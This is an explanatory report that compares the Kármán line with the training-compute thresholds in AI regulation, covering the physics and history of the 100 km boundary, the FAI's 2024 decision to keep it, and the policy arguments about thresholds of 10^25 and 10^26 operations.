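# The 100-kilometre edge of space as a precedent for compute thresholds in AI law

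## What are the two thresholds, and why compare them?

The Kármán line, at an altitude of 100 kilometres, is the most widely used boundary between the Earth's atmosphere and outer space. A compute threshold in AI law is the amount of computation used to train a model above which its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). Both kinds of line are round numbers on a continuous scale, with no visible break where the official category changes. The altitude line is more than sixty years old, while the compute thresholds date from 2023 and people already argue about whether they are obsolete. No published work seems to compare the two, so this report draws on a separate literature for each.

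### The altitude line

The atmosphere has no upper surface. It keeps thinning with height far above the orbits of many satellites, so anyone who wants an edge of space has to choose one. McDowell (2018), in *The Edge of Space*, cites a survey of almost 30 proposals from 1951 to 1962 alone. They ranged from 20 to 400 km, with most between 75 and 100 km.

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world air-sports federation, certifies flight records. Its statutes (FAI, 2023) define aeronautics as activity within 100 km of the Earth's surface and astronautics as activity above that. The FAI separated the two because the first person to reach orbit would otherwise have broken the aeroplane records for altitude, speed and distance all at once, and no aeroplane could ever have won them back. According to the FAI's *100km Altitude Boundary for Astronautics*, an informal group around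 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán looked for the height at which an aircraft would have to fly about as fast as a satellite just to stay up. The number they found was hard to remember (most of the calculations were in nautical miles), and Kármán apparently proposed 100 km as a nearby round figure. Bérend (2024), in *Some elements for the discussion about a modernized definition Of karman Line*, dates the FAI's adoption of that figure to 1960.

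In the late 1950s the US Air Force chose a lower threshold when it decided to award "astronaut wings" to pilots who flew above 50 statute miles (about 80 km), which McDowell also calls a "nice round figure". Robert White received the wings after flying the X-15 rocket plane to 95 km on 17 July 1962, but by the FAI's 100 km line he never reached space. Neither did four other X-15 pilots who flew above 50 miles: Robert Rushworth, Jack McKay, Bill Dana and Mike Adams. A sixth, Joe Engle, counts as a space traveller under both conventions, but only because he later flew on the Space Shuttle.

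Some legislatures have written the 100 km altitude into national law. Denmark's Outer Space Act of 2016 defines outer space as everything more than 100 km above sea level. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science explained in *The Danish Outer Space Act* (2018) that the government did this to give industry certainty about which launches the Act covers. The ministry added that Denmark was taking no position on where space begins in international law, which has no agreed definition.

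### Counting operations

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through the training data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

A compute threshold is a total number of operations, like the distance on a car's odometer, and not a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a 2024 report on the American rules, mistakenly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about a thousand such chips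 a year of continuous running, and 10^26 would take about ten thousand.

Outsiders seldom know how many chips a developer ran or for how long. They can often make do with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

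The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) contains no figure for training compute, but the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains the two numbers the formula needs: 49 billion active parameters per token and 33 trillion training tokens.

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is 3 percent short of 10^25, but the margin is not very reliable. The estimate counts only the small share of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters that it uses for any one token. Counting all of them would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds. The formula also leaves out some of the arithmetic, notably the work of relating the tokens of a long document to one another. And it covers only pre-training, the long main run, whereas DeepSeek then refined the model with further training, which counts towards the total under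 a recital of the EU's AI Act. Heim and Koessler put the usual size of such refinement at around 1 percent of pre-training, and at 14 percent in the largest case they knew of in 2024. Adding 1 percent would leave V4-Pro below 10^25, while adding 14 percent would bring it to 1.1 × 10^25.

So an outsider can place this model near the threshold with some confidence but can't say on which side. The research group Epoch AI estimates compute from parameters and data for some of the entries in its list *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. Where a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores.

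The higher figure, 10^26, which California uses to define a "frontier model", is ten times the lower one. DeepSeek could have reached it by training a model of the same active size on 340 trillion tokens, or by slightly more than tripling both quantities, to about 160 billion active parameters and 107 trillion tokens. The two compute figures are proportionally much further apart than the two altitudes, since 100 km is only a quarter more than 80 km. But training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, by Heim and Koessler's figures, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes only about twenty months.

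### Rules and standards

A legislature could require the developers of dangerous models to take precautions without setting a numerical threshold. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard, and somebody has to judge case by case whether it applies. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, whereas a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, which depends on one fact that anyone with the right instrument can check.

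A bright line has much the same appeal in both fields. Denmark wanted launch companies to know their legal position. An AI developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, so it learns of its duties before spending the money. Nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms, and that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored a California AI safety bill in 2024, defended its 10^26 threshold partly as a clear way to exclude many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, according to a letter quoted by ABC News.

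Such a rule can err in two ways. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases that the legislature had no reason to worry about, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that the legislature did have reason to worry about. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised the problem of over-inclusion by asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model as large as the 10^26 threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar objection in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff at 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that the cutoff would burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face was more worried about under-inclusion. Jernite told ABC News that developers were doing more with smaller models,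 and that a product with modest compute and many users could do harm without coming near the threshold.

A threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models had probably passed the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better measure or a second test alongside the first.

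People also change their behaviour once they know where a threshold is. A developer whose planned model comes out slightly above 10^25 can trim the training data and avoid the duties, with almost no loss of capability. If many do so, models will cluster just below the line. V4-Pro's estimated training compute would fit that pattern, but one model isn't evidence of clustering, because developers choose a model's size for many reasons. With altitude, the incentive is mostly to cross the line. Pilots and record-seekers want to get above it, and the Ansari X Prize, a competition for private spacecraft, required entrants to reach 100 km.

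Legislators can combine a rule with a standard. In the EU, using more than 10^25 operations to train a model creates only a presumption that it poses "systemic risk". The developer may contest that presumption, and the Commission's AI Office can also designate models on the basis of their capabilities. Heim and Koessler favour a similar approach, using the compute threshold to decide which models regulators look at and closer evaluation to decide what precautions each one needs.

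### Standing in for danger

Lawmakers use training compute as a measurable proxy for risk, much as they use a voting age as a proxy for maturity. More training compute lowers a model's error on its training task, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws, and a model with lower error tends to be more capable. A more capable model is more useful to someone who means harm, and more people come to rely on it and suffer if it fails. Each of these steps is only approximate, and the imprecision accumulates. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for risk.

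Their defence is that direct tests of capability or formal estimates of risk would track the danger more closely, but are hard to carry out and come late. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, the European Commission took a similar view in its 2025 guidelines, treating training compute as the most suitable measure for now, though an imperfect one. But the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research non-profit, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, acknowledged to ABC News that the thresholds do not capture exactly what their supporters want, but thought this a poor argument for having no rule at all. Part of this disagreement is empirical, since it depends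 on how closely compute tracks risk and whether that link is weakening. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, reports that the link between pre-training compute and capability has already weakened.

Kármán's group also used altitude as a proxy, for whether air or orbital speed was holding a vehicle up. But the FAI's line is now a naming cutoff, which settles what to call a flight and who counts as an astronaut. If 100 km is a poor choice, the result is that Robert White is left off a list of astronauts. McDowell wants a definition so that historians can answer questions such as how many astronauts have flown in space, and is content for physicists and lawyers to use other definitions for other purposes. A compute threshold is meant to be a danger cutoff. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that laws have to identify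 the models that pose the greatest dangers. If a model trained with 10^24 operations helps somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold will have failed in a way that a naming cutoff can't, even if it was clear and everyone obeyed it.

The distinction is blurry. In Denmark the altitude line decides whether the Outer Space Act applies to a launch, so it does more than define a word. And some defenders of compute thresholds want them for something close to naming. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day, and advise against tracking a fixed level of capability. The purpose of a threshold affects which way it should move. A threshold meant to name the leading group should rise as the leaders use more compute. There is a case for lowering one meant to catch every model with some dangerous ability, because better methods let developers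 reach the same ability with less compute.

The usefulness of the 100 km line to legislators setting compute thresholds therefore depends on what it shows about how to pick a number, who may change it, and when they should. The FAI picked a round figure near a calculated one and kept the power to revise it. In its *Statement about the Karman Line* (2018), the federation acknowledged a "compelling scientific case" for lowering the line to 80 km and proposed an international workshop. The line was still at 100 km in March 2024, when Bérend presented the federation's records commission with material for discussing a modernized definition. In Europe, the pressure to revise has come much sooner. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that the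 Commission had not committed to doing so. Developers plan around a fixed threshold even though the technology it measures keeps changing.

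## Does physics pick out 100 kilometres?

Physics narrows the edge of space to a band a few tens of kilometres deep, which includes 100 km. It can't narrow the band much further, because the answer depends on how completely orbital motion has to replace ordinary flight before people call it spaceflight. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell tried to turn Kármán's idea into an exact altitude and got about 77 km for a typical satellite. Nicolas Bérend, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also tried and got about 110 km for a hypothetical winged craft.

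### Flying until the wings stop mattering

The lift on a wing is proportional to the density of the air and to the square of the wing's speed. Air thins with height, so an aircraft has to fly faster the higher it goes. In air a quarter as dense, it must fly twice as fast to get the same lift.

On a flat Earth that would be the whole story. On a round one, the ground curves away underneath a fast vehicle, which therefore needs less lift to hold its height. Engineers treat this as a centrifugal force that offsets part of the weight. At a little under 8 kilometres a second it offsets all of the weight, and the vehicle is then a satellite, with or without wings. For steady level flight at any speed up to that,

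weight = lift + centrifugal force

M·g = ½·ρ·V²·S·C_L + M·V²/r

Here M is the vehicle's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and r the distance from the centre of the Earth. The lift coefficient, C_L, expresses how much lift the wing gets from its shape and angle. The vehicle's own properties come together in one number, the lift parameter λ = M/(S·C_L), which is roughly the mass that each square metre of wing has to hold up. Dividing the equation by M and solving for the speed gives

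V² = v² / (1 + ρr/2λ)

where v is the speed of a satellite in a circular orbit at the same height. The fraction V²/v² is also the share of the weight that centrifugal force carries.

At an altitude of 50 km, the air has less than a thousandth of its sea-level density. A vehicle with a lift parameter of 400 kg/m², the figure behind the chart that Kármán used, would have to fly at about 2.6 km a second to stay up there, and centrifugal force would carry 11 percent of its weight. Bérend calculates that this share reaches 95 percent at about 87 km and 99 percent at about 97 km. Lift decreases smoothly with altitude, and there is no height at which the wings suddenly stop working.

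Kármán illustrated the change with Captain Iven Kincheloe's record flight in the X-2 rocket plane. At 2,000 miles an hour and 126,000 feet (38 km), lift still carried 98 percent of the plane's weight. Kármán estimated that the proportions would be reversed at 300,000 feet (91 km), and the equation gives much the same result for a 400 kg/m² vehicle.

### What Kármán left behind

The argument is clear enough, but Bérend (2021), in *The Missing Calculation Behind the Original “Karman Line” Definition*, knows of no document in which Kármán calculates an altitude for the edge of space. Historians have had to rely on other people's accounts and one late lecture.

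The American space lawyer Andrew Haley introduced the idea in a 1957 conference paper, which put the "Kármán jurisdictional line" at 275,000 feet, or 83.8 km. Haley wanted to know how far up a country's control of its airspace should extend. He did not fully demonstrate the number in the paper. Bérend points out that Haley offered it as an illustration and warned that it might change significantly.

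Kármán's reasoning drew on a chart by Masson and Gazley of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their 1956 paper, *Surface-protection and cooling systems for high-speed flight*, is about protecting missiles and aircraft from heat. The chart plots altitude against speed and marks two limits. A vehicle that flies too slowly for its height can't stay up, and one that flies too fast overheats. Masson and Gazley assumed that the vehicle's skin would fail at about 2,000°F (1,090°C), which left only a narrow corridor for continuous flight.

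The space-law scholar Thomas Gangale thinks the boundary began as a misreading of this kind of work. According to The Verge (2018), Gangale sees Kármán's 83.8 km as mostly an attempt to say how high a plane could fly and still get lift, which others later took for the edge of space. The Journal of Space Law (2017) published Gangale's history as *The Non Kármán Line: An Urban Legend of the Space Age*. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past fits this account, quoting Kármán as telling aircraft designers that their main problem was to work out what temperatures to expect in flight. If Gangale is right, the 83.8 km figure partly reflects the heat-resistant materials of the 1950s, and better materials would have moved it.

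By April 1961, however, Kármán was certainly talking about space, in lectures at the University of Maryland that Bérend quotes. He called the limit of the atmosphere more a legal problem than a scientific one. He suggested that space could begin where centrifugal force becomes dominant and the vehicle turns into a satellite, at "300 or 400,000 ft" (91 to 122 km). The lift limit on the RAND chart turns steeply upwards in that range, which includes the FAI's 100 km but is above Haley's 83.8 km. The lectures are the best evidence of Kármán's own opinion, but he gave them a year after helping the FAI to choose 100 km, so they don't show what he thought in the mid-1950s.

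The FAI's account of how the group arrived at 100 km is weaker evidence. S. Sanz Fernández de Córdoba, whose father belonged to the group, wrote it decades later and acknowledges that nobody kept a record of the meetings. It combines the argument about aircraft with one about satellites, which need an engine to stay in orbit if they go too low. It doesn't give the calculated number that Kármán is supposed to have rounded. Sanz Fernández de Córdoba supports the 100 km line with the example of a Soviet satellite that made a few orbits just above it and then fell. McDowell identifies this as Kosmos-149, whose last orbit in US tracking data was about 201 km up.

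No one seems to know who first suggested 100 km. In a 2018 paper, McDowell credited the physicist Robert Jastrow with proposing it in 1957, but wrote in a 2024 correction that Jastrow had proposed 100 miles (161 km).

McDowell treats 100 km as an order-of-magnitude estimate, good enough to rule out 10 km and 1,000 km. On this reading, Kármán contributed the principle that space begins where orbital forces exceed aerodynamic ones, and a careful calculation puts the line near 80 km. In a 1963 book, Haley applied the principle to the drag on satellites and got 84 km. Bérend replies that Kármán actually proposed a range of 91 to 122 km, and that people wrongly present Haley's example as Kármán's calculation.

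The record favours Bérend on the altitude Kármán had in mind, at least by 1961, but it doesn't show that this altitude follows from the principle. Centrifugal force could count as "dominant" when it carries just over half the weight, or only when it carries nearly all of it.

### Drag against weight

McDowell replaces the winged aircraft with a satellite and compares its weight with the drag on it. Drag obeys the same law as lift, with a drag coefficient C_D in place of the lift coefficient and the satellite's cross-section A in place of the wing area:

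drag = ½·ρ·v²·A·C_D

A satellite of mass m in a circular orbit has v² = g·r. Substituting this into the ratio of weight to drag gives

R = m·g / (½·ρ·g·r·A·C_D) = 2/(B·r·ρ)

where B = C_D·A/m is the ballistic coefficient, the drag area for each kilogram of satellite. The strength of gravity has cancelled out. McDowell draws the line at R = 1, where the air pushes back on the satellite exactly as hard as gravity pulls it down.

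The International Space Station has a B of about 0.01 m²/kg, which McDowell uses as a typical value. With r at about 6.45 million metres,

ρ = 2 / (0.01 × 6.45 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^-5 kg/m³

The drag on the satellite equals its weight where the air is about one forty-thousandth as dense as at sea level. In the US Standard Atmosphere, a reference model from 1976, the air is that thin at 76.7 km. At 100 km it is thinner still, and the satellite's weight is about 55 times the drag.

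Most satellites have a B between 0.005 and 0.05, which puts the line between 72 and 87 km in the reference model. The real atmosphere varies with season, latitude and solar activity, so McDowell ran a more detailed model for every tenth day from 1960 to 2020, at four times of day and sixteen places, using the recorded or predicted solar activity for each date. The line stayed between 66 and 88 km.

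Much higher up, the Sun matters a great deal because it heats the air and makes it expand. According to *Where Space Begins*, McDowell's slides on the same work, the altitude at which gravity is a million times stronger than drag varies between about 250 and 350 km over the solar cycle. Near 80 km, the cycle makes hardly any difference.

A few satellites are far from typical. LARES, a very dense ball used for measuring the Earth, has a B of about 0.001, and its line is at around 60 km. Echo, a huge balloon, has a B of about 22 and a line well above 100 km. McDowell also considers using the lowest altitude at which any possible satellite could stay up, so that new technology couldn't change the definition. That satellite might be a solid ball of osmium, one of the densest metals, 10 metres across. But this would put the edge of space low enough for a weather balloon to reach, so McDowell keeps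 the typical value.

### Satellites that dip below 100 km

McDowell then compared the calculation with the orbits that satellites have survived. Most of the useful cases had elongated orbits, in which a satellite dips into the upper air for a few minutes at its lowest point, the perigee, and is much higher for the rest of each lap. McDowell searched an archive of 90 million sets of orbital data on 43,000 satellites and picked out 50 satellites that had kept a perigee below 100 km for at least two full laps. One of them, a Soviet Elektron satellite, appears to have made ten laps with a perigee of 85 km or less before it came down in 1997. An American Centaur rocket stage lasted four days with its perigee below 110 km, and for much of that time its perigee was between 80 and 95 km.

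Below that altitude, satellites soon fall. The Space Shuttle's discarded fuel tank, on an orbit with a perigee of 74 km, burned up the first time it reached perigee. The abstract of McDowell's *Does Space Start at 80 km?* (2019) gives 80 km as the perigee below which satellites never survive, but the slides give 70 km as the altitude below which there are no known survivors.

The US military's catalogue lists averaged orbits, and people usually convert these to heights above a perfectly spherical Earth. Finding the true height of a perigee can require a correction of about 10 km for the averaging and up to 22 km for the flattening of the Earth, which together can exceed the 20 km between the rival lines. McDowell made both corrections and excluded the worst data, but the tracking gets noisier as a perigee sinks below 100 km, so the general pattern is more reliable than the height of any single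 pass.

Circular orbits give a higher figure, because a satellite in one is always in the thicker air. The lowest that any satellite has kept up for several days is the 124 by 133 km orbit of China's Lixing-1, which lasted for three days in August 2016. If the lowest workable circular orbit marked the edge of space, that edge would be at about 125 km. McDowell rejects this test because a satellite on an elongated orbit would then leave space at every perigee and return minutes later. McDowell (2020), in *Where does outer space begin?*, makes the same objection to the 100 km line, since satellites with perigees of 80 to 90 km would repeatedly pass through some country's airspace. The objection is sensible, but it concerns how people would have to use the line, and it contributes as much as the orbital data to lowering McDowell's figure from 125 km to 80 km.

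The heights that aircraft and balloons can reach set a lower limit for the edge of space. The altitude record for a jet is 37.7 km, and an uncrewed Japanese balloon reached 53 km in 2002. The X-15 went much higher, but on rocket power, and McDowell argues that it was no longer using its wings at that height. McDowell calls the region between roughly 50 and 80 km a "forbidden zone", where neither aircraft nor satellites can stay. A line anywhere from the top of that zone to about 125 km would roughly match some physical limit on what satellites can do.

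The atmosphere's layers don't settle the matter either. McDowell favours the mesopause, the level at which the air stops getting colder with height and starts to warm up, and notes that its traditional altitude is 80 km. But the satellite measurements McDowell cites put it at about 86 km over the summer pole and 97 km over the equator and the winter pole. The higher figure is closer to the FAI's line than to McDowell's. Another natural boundary, the level above which the gases in the air no longer mix, is at about 100 to 120 km.

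### The fastest level flight

In *A variant of the Kármán line theory*, Bérend (2022) returns to winged flight and looks for an altitude that can be defined without deciding what "dominant" means. In Bérend's view, drawing the line where centrifugal force carries 95 or 99 percent of the weight would be as arbitrary as rounding to 100 km.

An aircraft has to fly faster the higher it goes, whereas a satellite in a higher circular orbit moves more slowly. A vehicle that climbed from winged flight into orbit would therefore have to speed up at first and then slow down. Bérend proposes an alternative boundary at the altitude where the required speed is greatest, the "maximum equilibrium velocity".

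To find it, write μ for the Earth's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant, so that g = μ/r². The earlier formula for the speed becomes

V² = μ / (r + ρr²/2λ)

The speed is greatest where the quantity in brackets is smallest. For every metre the vehicle climbs, r grows by one metre. The other term shrinks, because the air gets thinner. If density falls exponentially, it drops by a fraction 1/L for each metre climbed, where L is the scale height, the climb over which density falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. The second term therefore shrinks by ρr²/2λL per metre. (The r² in it also grows, but too slowly to matter.) The two changes cancel when

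ρr²/2λL = 1, or ρ = 2λL/r²

At these altitudes L is about 6 km. For a lift parameter of 400 kg/m² the required density comes to about 1.1 × 10^-7 kg/m³, and the atmosphere is that thin at roughly 110 km. Writing the density as ρ₀·e^(−h/L), where h is the altitude and ρ₀ the density at the bottom of the exponential curve, turns the condition into Bérend's formula for the altitude:

h = L × ln(ρ₀r²/2λL)

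The peak in required speed is a real feature of the equation, and Bérend's paper describes it as apparently new to the literature on the Kármán line. It is also so faint that a pilot passing through 110 km would not notice it. Between 100 and 120 km, the required speed stays within about 10 metres a second of its maximum of about 7,835 metres a second. At the peak, lift carries less than a thousandth of the vehicle's weight.

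The result also depends on a vehicle that nobody has built. The lift parameter of 400 kg/m² came from the aerospace scientist Heinz Haber, who used it in an earlier paper to represent the best that a future high-altitude craft might do, and Masson, Gazley and Kármán all kept it. Bérend acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A value of about 2,000 kg/m² would bring the line down to exactly 100 km, which Bérend describes as "backward compatibility" with the FAI's figure, but this would mean choosing the vehicle to get that figure.

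### Why better vehicles barely move the line

Both methods depend only slightly on the vehicle. The ballistic coefficient is an area per kilogram, so its reciprocal is a mass per square metre, which can be compared with the lift parameter.

| Test | Mass per unit of effective area (kg/m²) | Altitude of the line (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Drag equals weight (McDowell) | 20 | 86.7 |
| | 100 | 76.7 |
| | 200 | 72.0 |
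| Greatest speed in level flight (Bérend) | 200 | 112 |
| | 400 | 110 |
| | 800 | 105 |
| | 2,000 | 100 |

Making the vehicle five times heavier for its area lowers McDowell's line from 86.7 to 76.7 km and Bérend's from 110 to 100 km. In both cases the change is 10 km. The heavier vehicle needs air five times denser to produce the same effect on it, and the atmosphere supplies that density only a little lower down. The distance is the scale height multiplied by the natural logarithm of the change:

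6.2 km × ln 5 ≈ 6.2 × 1.6 ≈ 10 km

By the same arithmetic, doubling the mass per unit of area moves the line by about 4 km, and increasing it a hundredfold moves the line by less than 30 km. An engineer can't easily move the physical boundary much by changing a spacecraft's shape and density.

Changing the test makes much more difference than changing the vehicle. With the same atmosphere and the same value of 200 kg/m² for the vehicle, McDowell's method puts the line at 72 km and Bérend's puts it at 112 km. McDowell draws the line where the vehicle's weight equals the aerodynamic force on it. At Bérend's line, the weight is about 1,100 times the aerodynamic force. The vehicle's mass per unit area would have to increase about a thousandfold to move the line that far.

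McDowell argues that lift and drag give basically the same boundary, which is true for a given ratio. For a winged craft, a ratio of 1 means that lift and centrifugal force each carry half of the weight. In Kármán's comparison with the X-2, centrifugal force carries 98 percent of the weight at 91 km, which implies a ratio of nearly 50. Each tenfold increase in the ratio raises the line by about 14 km. McDowell's claim that 100 km is "always too high" is true of typical satellites if a ratio of 1 is the right test. For the same satellites, the FAI's line corresponds to a ratio of about 55, and no physical law makes a ratio of 1 a better test than 55 or 1,100.

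So the number has to be set by convention, but a number chosen this way keeps its physical meaning for a long time. Wings, engines and heat shields have improved greatly since 1960, but this has given the FAI little reason to move the line. McDowell's argument for 80 km uses a different test and decades of satellite tracking, but the calculation behind it would have given nearly the same answer for a satellite of 1960.

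## Has the 100-kilometre line ever been revised?

The FAI has kept the boundary at 100 km since it first wrote rules for space records. In March 2024, more than five years after the FAI had publicly leaned towards 80 km, its Astronautic Records Commission (ICARE) voted to keep the boundary at 100 km. The commission also adopted a new physical definition of the line, and chose the definition's one adjustable number so that the result would be 100 km.

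### The number in the record book

Bérend dates the line's adoption to 1960, but the year is slightly uncertain. The FAI's web article on the boundary puts the discussions in the mid-1950s but gives no year for the rule, and *National Laws and the Delimitation of Outer Space*, a 2019 conference paper, says "circa 1960". According to Ex Terra JSC's *Five “Grand Challenges” Launched by FAI*, the FAI's space records begin with Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, which fits Bérend's date.

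According to the FAI, Kármán first took the idea to the International Astronautical Federation (IAF), which organises the main annual space congress. The IAF accepted it without much interest, because it had no need to separate aircraft from spacecraft. The FAI needed the distinction to protect its aeroplane records. It set up a commission for astronautics, and a handful of Spanish, American, French and Soviet members did most of the work on the first rules.

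Those rules became Section 8 of the FAI's Sporting Code. The 2009 edition requires a flight to exceed 100 km to qualify for any space record (FAI, 2009). It also includes records for the greatest mass lifted to 100 km, and whether a mission counts as suborbital depends on the length of its path above 100 km. One distance record for suborbital craft runs from the point where the craft climbs through 100 km to the point where it descends through it.

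Lowering the line would therefore make some old and new records impossible to compare. Suppose a craft peaks at 110 km. If air resistance is ignored, the time it spends above a given height is proportional to the square root of the distance from that height to the peak:

time above 80 km ÷ time above 100 km = √(30/10) ≈ 1.7

With an 80 km line, the same flight would score about 70 percent more distance. The code requires a new record to beat the old one by 5 percent, so a pilot could repeat an old record flight exactly and set a new record.

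ICARE can amend Section 8 on its own authority, and it has removed several record categories while leaving the altitude unchanged. But the FAI's statutes also contain the 100 km boundary. The FAI's *International Day of Human Space Flight* (2024) explains, in connection with some of the commission's other proposals, that changes to the statutes need the approval of the General Conference, the annual assembly of the FAI's national members. A full change of the line would therefore have needed approval from both bodies.

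### The 2018 statement

On 30 November 2018, the FAI called the case for 80 km "compelling" in response to new research, evidently including McDowell's. It praised this research for combining satellite data and atmospheric modelling more thoroughly than anyone had before. It also accepted that earlier accounts had inadvertently misrepresented what Kármán calculated. It wanted to hold the proposed workshop jointly with the IAF in 2019.

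Private spaceflight made the question more pressing. Virgin Galactic's spaceplane reaches between 80 and 90 km, while Blue Origin's capsule goes a little above 100 km. WorldAtlas' *What Is The Karman Line?* notes that both companies claim to take passengers past the line. Both vehicles reach space if the boundary is at 80 km, but only Blue Origin's does if it is at 100 km.

The FAI also promised that if the research led to a new definition, it would review any performance between the date of the statement and the date the new definition took effect. A crew that flew to 85 km in 2019 would then not lose recognition just because the FAI took years to decide. The promise did not cover Robert White and the other X-15 pilots, who had flown half a century earlier, and the FAI had no flights to review because it never moved the line. It was still a sensible precaution, and any legislature that announces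 a review of a threshold has to decide how to treat cases that arise before the review ends.

There is no sign that the workshop took place. National Geographic's *Where is the edge of space and what is the Karman line* reports that McDowell doubted 2019 would bring a formal definition, but expected the pressure for one to grow with commercial activity. He presented the argument for 80 km at the IAF's congress that year, but as an individual paper. EurAsian Times' *A Space Tourist Must Pass The Earth-Space Borderline* reports that in 2021 the IAF's executive director, Christian Feichtinger, was still saying that experts from different countries had to work together on the question before governments made any decision.

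The commission's minutes are better evidence. When ICARE, which is responsible for the boundary, met online on 10 September 2021, its president, Anu Ojha, noted a three-year hiatus, and the members approved the minutes of their 2018 meeting. The commission had apparently not met in the year the workshop was due. Members debated the Kármán line at some length in 2021, but the published minutes contain no mention of a workshop (FAI, 2021).

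### What would a change be for?

Ojha told the 2021 meeting that the definitions of space and of an astronaut were among the commission's most pressing issues. The members wanted different things from a definition. Jean-François Clervoy, the French delegate and a former astronaut, listed four considerations: altitude, seeing a black sky and a round Earth, the time spent weightless, and whether the person was a passenger or essential to the mission. Henrik Åkerstedt of Sweden wanted to distinguish suborbital flights from orbital ones. Ojha pointed out that vehicles need thrusters and heat shields far below 100 km, which supports a lower line. Bérend, the commission's technical expert, thought that any limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

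Sergey Ananov of Russia asked what a change was meant to achieve and whether anyone really needed it. The minutes contain no direct answer. Markus Haggeney, the FAI's secretary general, said that, given the line's history, the federation would need a very good reason to give up 100 km. That put the burden of proof on those who wanted to move the line, although the FAI had called their case compelling three years earlier.

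Ananov's question was a good one, because much of the argument about space tourists isn't about altitude. The 2009 Sporting Code applies "astronaut" to crew members and to scientific personnel who take an active part in the mission. A tourist who only looks out of the window doesn't obviously qualify at 80 km, 100 km or any other height. There was also no queue of pilots waiting for a decision. According to the minutes of the 2021, 2023 and 2024 meetings, nobody had filed a new space record.

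By 2023 the commission had a concrete proposal to redefine the line, which Bérend presented, and the members discussed the importance of basing it on physics. According to the minutes from the FAI (2023), they also saw a need to win support before any change so that it would last. The FAI can amend its own code, but it does not fully control a 100 km line that others have copied into their own rules and textbooks.

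The commission was also rewriting Section 8, mainly because private companies had entered spaceflight since the 2009 edition. The members wanted to start from a "clean sheet" while keeping the old records. This was a good time to move the line, because they already had to work out how old records would fit into a new system. Comparing distances was a real difficulty, but the commission could have dealt with it by closing the old categories and opening new ones.

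### The vote

ICARE made its decision on 20 March 2024. Bérend, the FAI's technical expert, presented the test based on the greatest speed in level flight. With the lift parameter that Kármán had used, this test gives about 110 km, which is above the 100 km line, although the FAI had begun the review by considering a lower one.

According to the minutes (FAI, 2024), the group saw value in keeping 100 km "for practical reasons and continuity with the historical value". It regarded the line as a convention, "like the meter", and considered no altitude more valid than any other. It therefore decided to use the lift parameter that would produce 100 km. Based on Bérend's slides, that parameter is about 2,000 kg/m², five times the original value. Clervoy agreed with keeping the line and suggested thinking of a Kármán "box", a range of altitudes over which the change from aircraft to spacecraft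 could occur.

The motion was to keep the line at 100 km and to update the article on the FAI's website with Bérend's definition, including an explanation that other assumptions give other altitudes. It passed "with none opposed". The minutes give no count, but somebody may have abstained, since the votes on a new logo and on a set of spaceflight prizes are recorded as unanimous. McDowell attended as an observer, and the minutes record no objection.

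The records of the meeting also contain no rebuttal of the case for 80 km. Bérend's research had weakened the historical part of that case, but the satellite data that had impressed the FAI in 2018 still supported 80 km, and nobody at the meeting seems to have disputed them. The members treated the choice as one that data could not settle.

They were only partly right about that, since physics does rule out a line at, say, 30 km. The minutes describe Bérend's result as highly dependent on the lift parameter, but Bérend's slides more accurately call it relatively stable. The commission got down to 100 km only by choosing a considerably heavier vehicle for the same lift.

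### Since 2024

The FAI has done little to publicise the decision. Its news item of 12 April 2024 covered the revision of the Sporting Code but left out the vote on the line. Bérend had agreed to update the web article, but the copy on the FAI's 2025 website still listed its last update as 21 June 2004 and contained neither the new formula nor the new lift parameter.

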